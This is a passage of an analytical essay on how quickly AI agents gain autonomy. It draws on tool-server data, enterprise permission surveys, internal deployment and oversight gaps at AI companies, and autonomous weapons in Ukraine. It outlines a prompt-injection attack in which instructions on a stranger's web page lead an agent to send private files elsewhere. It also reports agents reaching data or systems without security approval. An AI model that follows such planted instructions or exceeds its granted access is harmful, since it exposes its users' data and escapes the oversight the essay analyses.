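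The method also counts each installation of a server as one use of every tool on it. If people installed two servers once each, one with four reading tools and the other with 20 action tools, action tools would make up 83% of measured use, even if every agent only read. Browser-control servers often split their work into many small tools, such as clicking, typing and scrolling, so the method may exaggerate the share of action tools. But only a large change in the mix of servers would produce the whole rise, and that change would itself mean that people were installing more servers that can act.

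The number of servers with tools for making payments rose 34-fold, from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026, while the total number of tools grew 36-fold. By the end of that period, about 8% of the servers offered payment tools. Most action tools still supported medium-stakes work such as administering computer systems. Stein found medical tools that process images, for example, but none that authorise prescriptions. He also notes that private systems may contain riskier tools than public ones.

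### What organisations handed over

Surveys give more direct evidence of what organisations allow agents to do, although many come from companies that sell security products. *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026) reported in October on a survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers. Seventy percent said they let AI take actions that would have needed human approval a year earlier. Only 49% could see and audit every action an agent took, and 62% agreed that they had deployed AI tools before setting up the right safeguards.

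If 70% of the organisations had given AI new authority and 51% couldn't audit everything it did, at least 21% must have been in both groups. 84% claimed visibility into how AI reaches their data and systems, so at least 35% made that claim without being able to audit every action. Many of these organisations would therefore struggle to learn from one step before taking the next.

Illumio, a security company, published the survey (Lagonsin, 2026, *Illumio warns AI authority is outpacing security controls*). It sells software that divides networks into segments so that an intruder or an agent can't move freely between them. Illumio concluded from the survey that businesses should restrict what AI can reach, which would also give them a reason to buy its product. But some of the answers weakened the case for that product, with only 27% of respondents saying that advanced AI had made segmentation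 more important.

A more basic limitation is that the survey's 70% figure doesn't show how large the change was in each organisation, only that it was widespread. An organisation that lets AI reset forgotten passwords counts the same as one that lets it pay suppliers, as long as a person had to approve those actions a year earlier.

Lagonsin also reports survey answers that better indicate the size of the steps. Twenty-six percent of respondents said that an AI agent or tool had connected to systems without security approval, and 24% said that AI had reached data it shouldn't have. The share comfortable with AI granting or revoking access permissions unsupervised was also 26%. In those respondents' organisations, an agent could decide how much access other agents get, and a person might find out only afterwards.

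More than half of 3,600 decision-makers said their AI could act on its own (Pogorelec, 2026, *87% say their AI controls need to work better*). The security company Palo Alto Networks reported that 40% of organisations struggle to retrace what their agents did (Pogorelec, 2026, *40% of organizations struggle to retrace AI agents’ actions*).

There is also evidence of restraint. Plumb (2026), in *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*, reported that 75% of the organisations VentureBeat surveyed in July let agents make some changes to live systems without human review, or planned to within a year. In August, only 56% did. Organisations rarely change their practices that much in a month, so part of the fall may come from differences in who answered, or from firms dropping plans they had never carried out. An earlier survey of 306 practitioners, cited by Stein,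 found that 68% typically let agents take at most ten steps before a person intervened.

### Why one token can be a large step

A manager usually gives a new employee more to do gradually, as trust grows. An agent often gets its access all at once, because a token typically gives access to everything the account's owner can reach.

Suppose an employee can use 30 of her company's systems and wants an agent to copy customer details between two of them. If she lets it use her own login, it can reach all 30. After six months of faultless copying, the company has good evidence about how the agent behaves in those two systems, but none about the other 28. As with the plumber's mailbox token, the agent got all its access on the first day, when the company knew least about it.

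An owner who gives an agent a credential to read her email may be granting more access than she realizes. Many websites let people reset a password through a link in an email, so an agent that can only read her mailbox may be able to take over her accounts at shops, suppliers and social networks, unless those accounts require a second form of proof.

Permissions can also be more dangerous together than separately. If an agent can read private files, read web pages written by strangers, and send messages, a stranger can attack it simply by putting instructions on a page to send the files somewhere. The programmer Simon Willison calls this combination the "lethal trifecta". Each permission may look like a small step to the person granting it, but whichever is granted last makes the attack possible.

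Organisations seem to be more cautious about letting agents change sensitive systems. In Cybersecurity Insiders' *AI Risk and Readiness Report* (2026), 53% said that agents could make changes in collaboration tools, 40% in email and 25% in code. Only 8% said the same of identity providers, the systems that control who can log in to what. That order is sensible, but the 8% took a very large step, because an agent that can change an identity provider may be able to create new accounts and give them access to everything else.

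Many organisations give their agents broader credentials than the work requires. According to Okta's *Global CISO Insights 2026*, 21% use shared credentials or service accounts with broad permissions. Cequence, another security vendor, found that 94% of the IT and security leaders it surveyed trusted that their agents had no more access than they needed, but only a third enforced this.

Agents also tend to keep their access after companies stop using them. SecureWorld's *Enterprises Say Their AI Agents Are Secure; the Data Say Otherwise* describes a report in which 30% of agent pilot projects had been paused indefinitely, discontinued or abandoned. Most had involved real credentials that nobody cleaned up afterwards.

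### Narrow and expiring credentials

The alternative is to give each agent its own credentials, which cover one job and then expire. OAuth, a widely used standard for granting access without sharing a password, already allows much of this. The user approves a list of permissions, such as reading a calendar, and the service issues a token that covers only those. The payment tokens for one seller and one amount are limited in a similar way.

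Issuing tokens that expire, rather than permanent ones, could restore some of the observation period. If a token lasts 30 days, someone has to renew it about twelve times a year and can check each time what the agent did with it. Approval fatigue could also lead people to renew tokens without checking.

Narrow credentials require someone to know in advance what the agent will need. Raghu Nandakumara of Illumio told Zorz that this is hard with a new agent, and that nobody wants to disrupt the workflow that made it useful. Organisations therefore plan to restrict the agent once they understand it better, "but that day rarely comes". The agent starts with the most access and is supposed to lose some of it later, which is the reverse of a gradual increase in autonomy. Of the controls Illumio asked about, respondents chose a list of permitted actions least often, and only a quarter named it as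 one of their two main controls.

Browser control is a bigger obstacle to narrow credentials. A calendar service can issue a token that only reads calendars, but an agent using a signed-in browser shares its owner's session, and the website may not be able to tell them apart. Stein makes a related point about tools. A rule can block a tool with an obvious risk, such as one that transfers cryptocurrency, or require a person to confirm its use. But a rule about a browser tool can't distinguish downloading a file the user needs from downloading malware. The growth of general-purpose tools is therefore making narrow credentials less effective, even as the standards for them improve.

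Those standards also have to provide a way to identify who is acting. Cloud Security Alliance's *Securing Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), which the identity company Strata commissioned, notes that most identity systems were built for people. When an agent uses a person's login, the log attributes the agent's actions to that person. In a later survey, Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026), 68% of organisations couldn't clearly tell agents' actions from people's. Such an organisation can keep complete logs and still learn little from them about what its agents did.

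In 2025 MCP's developers added rules for OAuth, and then required applications to request tokens for a particular server, so that a token issued for one would not work on another. Another OAuth extension lets a token identify both the person who delegated a task and the software carrying it out. In February 2026 the US standards agency NIST proposed a project on how organisations should identify agents and authorise their actions. These measures would make small increases in autonomy possible and easier to observe, but a user could still approve every permission requested.

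### The curve and the single grant

In Stein's figures, action tools' share of downloads rose fairly smoothly from about a quarter to about two thirds in sixteen months, which looks like growth that people could watch and respond to. Regulators can use the figures this way. Stein's monitoring was part of a collaboration with the Bank of England, which wants early warning of agents that move money.

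But the curve shows almost nothing about step size. An email tool counts as one download whether its user gives it a test mailbox or a chief executive's. Stein also recorded each server's tools only once, so a server that could only read in January but could delete files by June would look unchanged. The Illumio survey has the same gap.

Individual grants of access are much more abrupt than the aggregate curve suggests. A person who connects a browser agent to her signed-in accounts takes it from no access to nearly full access in a few minutes, and the agent has no history with those accounts for her to judge it by. As with Claude Code, the aggregate grows smoothly only because people make the switch on different days. An agent's power to do harm changes with each grant, so each grant would have to be gradual for autonomy to grow in small steps. Outside products where a large company controls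 the stages, most grants on record from 2023 to 2026 were sudden.

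## Internal deployment at AI companies

An AI developer's staff may use a model for months before the company has finished it, tested it and decided to sell it. A gradual increase in autonomy would therefore have to start inside the company, before customers connect agents to their signed-in accounts.

### Why the strongest models start inside

AI researchers are scarce and expensive, so a model that can do part of their work is valuable to its developer before any customer pays for it. The model also helps to build its successor, which can then do more of the research. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) expect this to create a "winner takes all" dynamic, in which the company furthest ahead is also best placed to extend its lead. Such a company has reasons to reserve more of its AI systems for its own use instead of selling access to them. Stix and colleagues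 think companies may use a growing number of their best systems only internally, possibly for as long as those systems are in service.

AI researchers are divided about whether models with advanced coding or research abilities will be increasingly reserved for internal use at companies or governments. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025, mostly academics and current and former employees of leading AI companies. By their summary, 17 expected this to happen.

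The more detailed count is less lopsided. Of the 20 participants who gave a clear answer about models that can meaningfully speed up AI research, ten expected companies to keep them internal, four expected public release, and six gave mixed answers. Even if all six mixed answers leaned towards internal use, the total would be only 16, so "about half clearly expected it" is a safer summary than "two thirds did". The sample also wasn't random, as only 25 of the 182 researchers invited took part.

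Twelve participants cited competitive advantage as a reason to keep a model internal, since a company that sells a research-capable model also speeds up its rivals' research. Ten pointed out that chips serving customers can't run experiments at the same time. One former researcher at a leading company guessed that $100,000 of computing power might do the work of $1 million in researchers' salaries, in which case few customers could outbid the company's own research department. Ten participants mentioned money as a reason to release models. A startup founder said that AI companies "need to raise another $20 billion every year" and have to show investors growing revenue, so holding a model back is expensive.

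A company can satisfy both pressures by keeping its largest model for internal use and selling smaller ones trained on its outputs, as one participant expected. Customers would then test a different model from the one with the most access, so years of good behaviour from the smaller model would be only indirect evidence about the larger one.

### What a company's own agents can reach

*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) compares the access that customers and staff get. A customer's agent usually runs behind content filters, on a model trained to refuse harmful requests, and through an interface that meters and logs its activity. Staff often use "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request. Their agents may read the company's private code, change experimental code, and start training runs, the long computations that produce or modify a model. An employee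 with the right permissions can also rewrite an agent's standing instructions, and might do so maliciously or just badly.

Internal agents can also work in groups, with one agent choosing which others to call. Suppose one agent writes a script that cleans training data, a second checks the script, and a third trains a model on the result. As with Willison's "lethal trifecta", each permission looks modest on its own, but together they let AI systems change what the next model learns without anyone looking at the data. Kwon and Casper argue that no single checkpoint captures this combined risk.

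They also expect internal systems to change more continuously than products do. Customers want stable versions, so products change on known release dates, but staff can tolerate less stability. Engineers might retrain an internal model on company data on Tuesday and connect it to another system on Thursday. Each change may well be smaller than a product release, as a gradual increase in autonomy requires. But without release dates, there is no obvious time to stop and observe the system, and the observation period can disappear without anyone deciding to shorten it.

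Outsiders also see little of internal deployment. Unless the company chooses to disclose something, internal use produces none of the user complaints, independent research, press coverage or close attention from competitors that follow a public release. Kwon and Casper contrast this with nuclear plants, which have government inspectors on site, and with drug companies, which must submit trial protocols before they test a drug.

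A review of four legal frameworks in the US and Europe, as they stood in January 2026, found that some left it unclear whether internal use was covered. Others required periodic reports but didn't define which changes to a system required a new report in between. Regulators also had no independent way of finding out which internal systems existed, so they couldn't know what to ask about. Stix and colleagues had earlier read more than 20 passed or proposed legal texts and were somewhat more hopeful, because in most of them the word "deploy" could cover internal use. The two findings are compatible, since a law can apply to an internal system that the regulator doesn't know exists.

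### How much work moved to agents

The best public figures come from the companies themselves. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote a low single-digit percentage of the code staff merged into the company's codebase before the Claude Code preview in February 2025, and more than 80% by May 2026. Anthropic counts only lines that went into production and that it can trace to Claude. Its leaders have estimated 90% or more when they include scripts and experimental code.

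This measures who writes the code rather than autonomy, since Claude could write every line while engineers read and approved each one. Other figures from the same source relate more directly to autonomy. The fall in staff interventions during late 2025 continued into 2026. By May 2026 Claude succeeded at 76% of the tasks with the least specific instructions, up from about 26% six months earlier, though Claude again judged the results.

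In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated a fourfold gain from Claude Mythos Preview over using no AI. Anthropic suspects that this estimate was also somewhat high.

The volume of code still matters for oversight, because someone has to check all of it, whether or not it is useful. An engineer who spent one hour a day reading her colleagues' changes in 2024 would need her whole working day to read eight times as much code with the same care. Anthropic reports that human review has become a bottleneck. A Claude reviewer now reads proposed changes before they merge. In Anthropic's retrospective test, this reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on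 the claude.ai website. All of those bugs had reached customers, so catching a third would have been a real improvement, though it would be a poor result for a reviewer working alone.

OpenAI's researchers made a similar shift within a few months. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026), the research department's agents worked fewer total hours than its people until June, but by mid-August they did 3.1 workdays for every human workday. Even if every researcher had done nothing but supervise, the department would have had only about 19 minutes of human time for each hour of agent work.

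Use was very uneven. In mid-August, the median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day at list prices, while those in the top tenth by use each used more than $7,000. Fortune (2026) noted that a few people seemed comfortable running many agents, while most used them more sparingly. The median had risen to $2,400 a day by November, according to OpenAI's follow-up, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026). The people running the most agents may be very good at managing them, but they have the least time to watch each one.

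OpenAI estimated that in October its agents completed, without help, 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but failed at about 75% of those that involved writing inference code, the software that runs a finished model (also reported in Udinmwen, 2026, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*). A manager who set one permission level based on the 46% average would give the agent too much freedom with inference code and too little with monitoring.

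In the six months before the September figures, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. Very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning, and people still decided which results to pursue and which systems to deploy.

### How much faster the models improve

More code and more experiments don't necessarily produce better models. To find out whether progress itself had sped up, staff from the evaluation organisation METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that progress on well-specified tasks was about twice as fast as it had been between March 2024 and October 2025.

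The main evidence was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to standard tests than its rivals' models.

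A figure of 1.9 means that Anthropic made as much progress in one year as it would have made in nearly two at its earlier pace. At 1.4, the year's progress would equal about 17 months at that pace, and at the extremes it would equal 13 or 35 months.

METR tentatively guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in computing power didn't explain the change, and that it saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year.

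Outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could speed up other AI developers. METR could publish its main conclusions and disclose that there were redactions. It also said that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations. METR took no payment for the work, which makes its account more credible. Still, competition makes disclosure harder, because the evidence that would best show outsiders how large the steps are is also what rivals would most like to read.

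Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR but took no part in the assessment, thinks a doubling in the pace of AI progress matters more than it sounds. In Cotra (2026), *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, she notes that models improve through more computing power in training and through better methods. For example, if each contributes one unit of progress a year, the total is two. If the total doubles to four while computing power still contributes one, better methods must contribute three, so researchers are improving methods three times as fast as before.

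They also need computing power to test their ideas. If labour and experiments matter equally, and experiments don't speed up, then the rate at which researchers find better methods rises with the square root of their labour:

speed-up in labour = (speed-up in methods)².

Tripling the speed therefore takes nine times as much research labour. Cotra allows for a range of two to three times faster, which gives four to nine times as much labour. She then raises her guess to about ten, because faster research uses up the easy improvements sooner. Anthropic staff informally reported a figure of about twelve.

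That agreement is less reassuring than it looks, because people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them and the square depends on the assumption that labour and experiments matter equally. Cotra also argues that the acceleration could compound and "naively" implies superintelligence within a year. That is even less certain, as her qualifier suggests. But the case against a gradual ramp doesn't depend on an explosion, because even a steady doubling would cause trouble for anyone who reviews permissions on a fixed timetable.

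### The same permissions, a stronger model

Suppose an AI company lets its agents start small experiments and edit training code without approval, after checking that this is reasonably safe. The agents help its researchers build a better model sooner, and the new model takes over the old one's permissions because staff want their tools to keep working. By the next review, agents with the same permissions can do much more harm than the ones the company checked, and a list of permissions would not show the change.

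Suppose the company reviews its agents' permissions every six months and measures the agents by the longest task they can complete, in the hours it would take a skilled person. At the first review, they can complete an eight-hour task. That length doubles every six months at the old pace of progress, and every three months at twice that pace.

| Review | Task length at the old pace | Task length at twice the pace |
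|---|---|---|
| Start | 8 hours | 8 hours |
| 6 months | 16 hours | 32 hours |
| 12 months | 32 hours | 128 hours |
| 18 months | 64 hours | 512 hours |

If *T* is the time between reviews and *d* is the doubling time, the task length grows between reviews by a factor of

2^(*T*/*d*).

Halving the doubling time *d* squares this factor, from two to four in the example. For a company that reviews only once a year, it would rise from four to 16, so the increase is largest for companies that review least often. Anthropic, citing METR's measurements, reports that the actual doubling time has fallen from about seven months to about four. For a company that reviews every six months, that would raise the factor from 1.8 to 2.8.

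The harm an agent can do doesn't grow steadily with the length of its tasks, because dangerous capabilities can appear suddenly. Faster progress makes it more likely that one appears between two reviews.

The review also takes time. If it lasts two months, the agents' task length grows by 26% in that time at the old pace and by 59% at the new one. By the time it ends, even a careful review describes agents that the company's staff no longer use.

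Reviewing every three months would bring the factor back down to two, but faults wouldn't appear or get fixed any sooner. A company could instead tie the review to capability, so that permissions lapse whenever a new model scores well above the last one the company checked. A waiting period would at least delay a new model's most consequential use. Anthropic, for example, is trying out a 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model for capabilities research.

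Outside reviews are slower still. In May, METR (2026) published its review of the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report, and judged that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion. METR criticised a staff survey for its small sample, among other things, and thought Anthropic had overlooked how much AI could speed up research before fully automating it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), on the August edition, came out in November. METR agreed that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

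Both reviews appeared about three months after the reports. If research moves at twice its earlier pace, three months bring as much progress as six months did before. The public version of the August report was also more confident than the private one. It stated that AI was speeding up research "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the central estimate in the private version was just below two, and that Anthropic considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators. The public wording was accurate, but "about two" would have been more informative.

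### Logs, experts and bottlenecks

Internal deployment may well be safer than this suggests, because an AI company's staff understand models better than almost any customer and can fix the problems they find. OpenAI, for example, found problems during limited internal use that its tests had missed, which is how small steps are meant to work. A fault that first appears among a few hundred researchers also does less damage than one that first appears among a billion users.

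*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath et al., 2026) points out that AI systems also produce extensive logs and written reasoning, which can make their work easier to audit than a person's. A company can monitor everything its agents do, a level of scrutiny few employees would accept. Automation may also give researchers more time for oversight, unless they use that time to build the next model.

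The records help only if the monitoring covers what the agents do, and in 2026 outside testers found gaps in one company's monitoring of its internal agents. Experts can also get approval fatigue, as the settings files of OpenAI's own staff showed, and they can lose touch with work they no longer do themselves. One Anthropic employee described days when everything breaks and "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". This is one person's anecdote about a bad day, but the employee lacked the knowledge that an expert supervisor is supposed to have.

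Companies can restrict internal models quickly when they want to. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI found preliminary evidence that its Astra model might have critical hacking abilities, and it moved work with Astra into more secure research environments. In the training work OpenAI analysed, the computing power used by Astra-class models fell by 59% over the following week. Other models took up about 85% of the freed computing power. The restriction slowed work on the riskiest model, but research overall continued at much the same scale.

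A separate argument is that the feedback loop is slower than it looks in theory. In 11 of the interviews by Field and colleagues, participants named computing power as a possible limit. Fifteen participants distinguished between having research ideas and carrying them out, and many expected AI to find the ideas harder. One researcher at a leading company rejected the idea of a sudden switch to self-improvement, saying, "to me, it seems much more gradual." Anthropic's data give some support to the distinction between having ideas and carrying them out. Its staff found 129 moments where a researcher had taken a wrong turn, and a Claude model judged that Mythos Preview suggested a better next step in 64% of them. Where the researcher's choice was strong, Claude models did better only about 20% of the time.

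Anthropic also cites Amdahl's law, the computing equivalent of the economists' point about weak links. If AI makes 80% of the work ten times faster and leaves the rest unchanged, all the work together takes 0.2 + 0.08 = 0.28 of the original time, so the company works only about 3.6 times as fast.

These bottlenecks do slow progress, but METR's estimate already includes them. Anthropic's models improved about twice as fast with all of them in place. A bottleneck can also ease suddenly. For example, if an agent succeeds at monitoring a training run 79% of the time and at writing inference code 25% of the time, and the two are independent, it would complete a project that needs both unaided about 20% of the time. If its coding became as good as its monitoring, that would jump to 62%.

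Anthropic reports that human code review is its bottleneck. The reassuring case is weakest here, because a company can speed up by dropping the review. If the slow fifth of the work in the Amdahl example were all people checking AI's work, dropping the checks would make the company 12.5 times as fast instead of 3.6. A professor whom Field and colleagues interviewed expected that once people became the bottleneck, "the companies will try to remove the humans". The accounting firm had the same incentive to drop its last approvals.

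### Measuring the oversight gap

Whether oversight is keeping up is partly a factual question, and companies could measure that part. Chan and colleagues define the *oversight gap* as the difference between how much oversight AI research needs and how much it gets. This gap is distinct from a company's ability to provide oversight, since a company may have enough qualified people and still decide that checking takes too many resources.

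For example, agents might propose 1,000 changes a week, of which 300 are important enough to need a careful human check. If staff can check 200, the gap is 100. If the agents then propose twice as many changes and the staff stay the same, 600 changes need a check and the gap quadruples to 400. Better agents could shrink the gap by making fewer mistakes, so that fewer changes need checking.

Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics for research automation and its effects. Several apply directly to a gradual increase in AI autonomy. A company could keep a regularly updated list of what its AI systems may do with and without approval. It could also record how researchers divide their time, and how far AI influences major decisions such as whether to start a training run. Chan and colleagues consider these three the most feasible starting points for tracking oversight. Other metrics take more work,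 such as counting AI systems' attempts to subvert real research, or comparing how many defects turn up in work that people checked closely and work that they didn't.

No single metric would be enough. In the six-month example above, the agents' abilities double or quadruple while the permission list stays the same, so a company that tracked only permissions would miss the change. It would have to compare the list with test results for the current model. In tests of whether monitoring catches deliberate sabotage, researchers instruct the AI to misbehave, so the results don't show whether an AI would attempt sabotage unprompted.

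Some of these figures are commercially sensitive, for the reason Anthropic gave for its redactions. Chan and colleagues suggest that companies report them to governments in confidence, possibly as industry-wide totals. However, totals would hide which company's gap is growing fastest. Almost all the researchers Field and colleagues interviewed favoured some form of transparency, but they were split on fixed red lines.

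Stix and colleagues want companies to test a new system for scheming before staff can use it, to limit access to people who need it, and to set up a board to supervise these decisions. Companies would also give selected government agencies a description of the system and its safety measures beforehand, so that someone outside the company would at least know when a new model was in use there.

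## Military competition and autonomy in weapons and planning

An army that keeps a human check longer than its rivals can lose soldiers, where a company might lose sales, and the enemy will try to make the check as harmful to the army as possible. Armed forces have three main reasons to remove the operator from a weapon's decisions: the operator may be too slow to respond to an attack, the enemy may jam the radio link, and one person can't steer many machines at once. Each can lead armed forces to increase autonomy in small steps during peacetime and in a jump during a war.

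Suppose a ship's radar detects a missile 10 km away, and an officer needs 15 seconds to identify it and approve a shot. At 300 metres a second the missile arrives in 33 seconds, which gives her enough time. At 1,000 metres a second it arrives in 10 seconds, which doesn't. Missiles may get faster gradually, but above one particular speed she can no longer approve the shot in time, much as the accounting firm's reviews stopped being worthwhile at one particular error rate. Navies accepted decades ago that last-ditch defence might leave no time for approval. The American Phalanx gun can detect, track and fire at a missile by itself while a sailor supervises. A navy at peace could extend this kind of automatic mode to one type of target at a time, but a captain who expects a mass attack can turn it on in a moment.

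Jamming gives armies a reason to make drones more autonomous, which can happen gradually or all at once. The pilot of a small attack drone steers it by radio while watching its video, and often loses the link close to the target. Engineers can let software steer for the last 300 metres, then for the last kilometre, and each version is a small step. But once the software can recognise vehicles, a setting determines whether a drone that has lost its pilot continues to the vehicle the pilot marked or looks for another one. An army losing most of its drones to jamming could change that setting on thousands of them overnight.

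Adding drones to an attack can also leave an operator without time to approve each target. If she needs 20 seconds to check a target and the drones arrive within a minute, she can check targets for three of them. Checking for eight would take 2 minutes and 40 seconds, so she has to approve the attack as a whole or let the drones choose. Going from three drones to four is a minor change for the engineers, but it is enough to prevent her from checking every target.

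### Fast weapons and strategic stability

In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* (2017), the physicist Jürgen Altmann and the political scientist Frank Sauer imagine two hostile swarms of autonomous weapons facing each other at short range in a crisis. Each side has to program its swarm to react at once, because a swarm that reacts late may be destroyed. If one swarm mistook a glint of sunlight for a rocket flame, a battle could start before any person noticed. Neither side can test how the two swarms would interact, because neither will share its software with the other. An army might therefore increase its swarm's autonomy in small, closely observed steps and still know nothing about the interaction most likely to start a war.

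Paul Scharre, who helped write the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, compares the danger to the stock market's "flash crash" of May 2010, when automated trading helped drive American share prices down about 9% within minutes. Exchanges can halt trading when prices fall too fast, but Scharre points out in *Army of None* (2018) that nobody can halt a "flash war" in the same way. He measures a weapon's risk largely by the damage it could do before a person regains control, which is close to the idea of step size. A faulty program that misidentifies a target can repeat the mistake in every weapon that runs it, whereas a human gunner makes it only once.

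In *When Speed Kills* (2019), the political scientist Michael Horowitz accepts that fear of losing quickly could push states to automate. But he also sees commanders' preference for predictable weapons as a reason for restraint. A weapon has to work alongside infantry, aircraft and artillery, and one that behaves unpredictably may kill the soldiers it was supposed to protect. Even a commander with no ethical objection to autonomous weapons would therefore reject an unreliable one.

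This is probably the best reason to expect small steps in peacetime. The reason is weaker in a war where the existing weapon mostly fails, because a commander may prefer an erratic drone that often hits its target to a controllable one that rarely reaches it. Commanders can also misjudge which weapons are predictable. American Patriot air-defence batteries, which rely heavily on automation, shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq in 2003, killing three airmen.

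### Drones in Ukraine

The war in Ukraine has produced the fullest public record of weapons becoming more autonomous under enemy pressure. At first, pilots flew nearly all small attack drones by hand. Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of Britain's Royal United Services Institute reported in February 2025 that 60% to 80% of Ukraine's drones of this type failed to reach their targets.

Automatic guidance in the last part of the flight was the first widely sold remedy. The pilot marks a target on the screen, and software steers the drone into it even if the link fails. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, wrote in March 2025 that autonomous navigation raised the success rate from 10–20% to 70–80%, so a unit would need one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine. These figures are roughly consistent, since a 15%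 hit rate means about seven drones per hit on average and a 75% rate means 1.3.

The size of the gain is uncertain. The British figures imply that 20% to 40% of manually flown drones arrived, a higher rate than the CSIS starting point. Guidance multiplied the success rate by anywhere from under two to eight, depending on which ends of the ranges one compares. The two institutes may also have defined success differently, because a drone can reach a tank without destroying it.

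Even so, CSIS counted only about 10,000 AI-enabled drones among the nearly two million that Ukraine acquired in 2024, or 0.5%. In July 2025 the company Auterion said it would deliver 33,000 guidance kits to Ukraine by the end of the year, enough for less than 1% of the roughly 4.5 million small attack drones Ukraine planned to buy in 2025. Other companies sold similar modules, so the true share was presumably higher.

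Ukraine also found a way to defeat jamming without removing the pilot. A fibre-optic drone unrolls a thin cable that carries the pilot's commands and can't be jammed. Vivdych reported in *20% to 70%* (2026) that fibre-optic models had grown from about a fifth to 70% of the drones used by Ukraine's National Guard by September 2026. This is good evidence against the idea that jamming forces armies to automate. But the cable limits the drone's range, and it doesn't help one pilot fly ten drones at once.

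Target recognition goes further, because the software may find the vehicle as well as follow it. *Без GPS і постійного зв’язку*, a September 2026 article on AI in drones and missiles by the Ukrainian news agency УНН, described software that navigates, recognises targets and corrects a route under jamming but can't yet fully replace the operator. There are reports of greater autonomy in some cases. Ukraine's security service said that when it attacked Russian airbases with 117 smuggled drones on 1 June 2025, some lost their signal and continued under AI guidance to targets chosen beforehand. The same month, Ukrainian military intelligence said a Russian drone called the V2U could search for and select targets by itself. That is one side's description of its enemy's weapon, and it is little evidence of how often the drone does this.

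Coordinating drones in groups is the least common of these uses. The Wall Street Journal reported in September 2025 that a Ukrainian unit had used software from the company Swarmer in more than 100 operations. People set the target and authorised the attack, and the drones coordinated the timing of their strikes. The unit usually flew three drones together, though others had used eight and the company had tested 25.

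| Function | What the operator does | How widely armies used it in 2025 and 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Manual flight, by radio or cable | Steers all the way | Most small attack drones |
| Guidance in the last part of the flight | Marks the target | Tens of thousands of drones, but a small share |
| Target recognition | Usually confirms the target | Some drones in combat, with few reliable reports of a drone choosing alone |
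| Coordinated groups | Authorises the attack | Small groups in combat, larger ones in tests |

So far, autonomy seems to have grown gradually rather than in one jump. Ukraine has also observed the steps unusually well, because it gives units points for hits they can prove on video, which they can exchange for new drones. Developers can learn what works from thousands of recorded attacks. But a drone that attacks after losing its link to the pilot may send back no video, so unless another aircraft films the strike, there may be no evidence of how the drone behaves on its own.

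Enemies also adapt to AI drones. The Ukrainian news site LB.ua reported in October 2026 that the use of these drones was growing, and discussed decoys as a defence against them. A jammed drone usually crashes, whereas a deceived one hits the wrong thing, so greater autonomy can change how drones fail as well as how often. But when a country is under attack, more people die while it waits to study such failures. UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?* presents this as a choice between survival, autonomy and ethics.

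### What the Pentagon reviews

The United States has a formal check on the step from weapons that follow a target to weapons that choose one. The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, a directive issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023, defines a weapon as autonomous if, once activated, it can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. The directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it doesn't ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve each shot.

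Covered weapons need two rounds of senior approval, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). The under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must agree before formal development begins. The second approval comes before the weapon goes into service, with the under secretary for acquisition replacing the under secretary for research.

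Most weapons in use in Ukraine would not need this review. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt, including a drone that steers itself into a vehicle its pilot has marked. The directive also exempts supervised systems that defend bases, ships and vehicles against incoming weapons, and autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against equipment. It doesn't cover cyber weapons at all. The directive sensibly requires review once a weapon starts to choose whom to attack, but a weapon still counts as semi-autonomous if an operator selects a whole group of targets for it to attack.

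The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of "urgent military need". Under a law summarised by AGORA, a database of AI policy, the department must tell the defence committees in Congress about any waiver within 30 days and explain its reasons. A waiver lets an army take a step in one day that would otherwise need two rounds of approval. Congress might hear of it a month later, and in a drone war the software could have changed several times by then.

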